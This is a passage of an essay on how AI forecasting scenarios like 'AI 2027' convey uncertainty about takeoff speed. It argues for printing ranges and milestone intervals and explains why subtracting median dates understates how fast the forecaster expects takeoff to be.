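Uncertainty boxes work for some readers. *LessDoom* noted that the scenario repeatedly mentions ranges, and agreed with them. Harms thought readers could too easily miss the warning that the story was faster than its authors expected, since it appeared in places such as the first footnote. One of the scenario's authors conceded that they perhaps should have signaled this more strongly, but worried that more caveats would have damaged their credibility with readers unused to them.

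A range of speeds is more informative than a general warning. The authors' range, from five times faster to five times slower, would turn nine months into anything from under two months to almost four years. Readers would be unlikely to miss that range if it were printed beside the December 2027 heading. But it might still be too narrow. When Lifland spoke to Filan, his 80th percentile for the time from automated coding to superintelligence was about ten years, which means he saw a one-in-five chance that the takeoff would take longer.

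The most direct correction would be to list the time between milestones. *AI 2027* has a table of milestones, but it gives only dates, so readers have to work out the intervals themselves. The AI Futures Project's summary page is clearer because it puts five milestones, including a "superhuman remote worker" with a multiplier of 100, on a timeline where readers can see how close together they are. Kokotajlo once asked the writer of an undated AI story to add dates so that readers could judge whether things were happening too quickly.

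When an author forecasts with probabilities, subtracting one median date from another can make takeoff look slower than the author expects. Lifland's median dates for automated coding and for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. The two figures differ because each wait could turn out to be very long. Suppose automating coding is equally likely to take one, two or six years, and so is the next step, independently of the first. The median is two years for automated coding and seven for both steps together. Subtracting gives five years for the next step, although its own median is two. A scenario should therefore give the elapsed time as a separate forecast.

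None of this would have helped readers of the 2021 essay, because its last chapter ends before the milestones begin. An author who stops that early could add a short note on what they expect to happen next and how soon. Kokotajlo wrote one, but in the comments and more than a year later.
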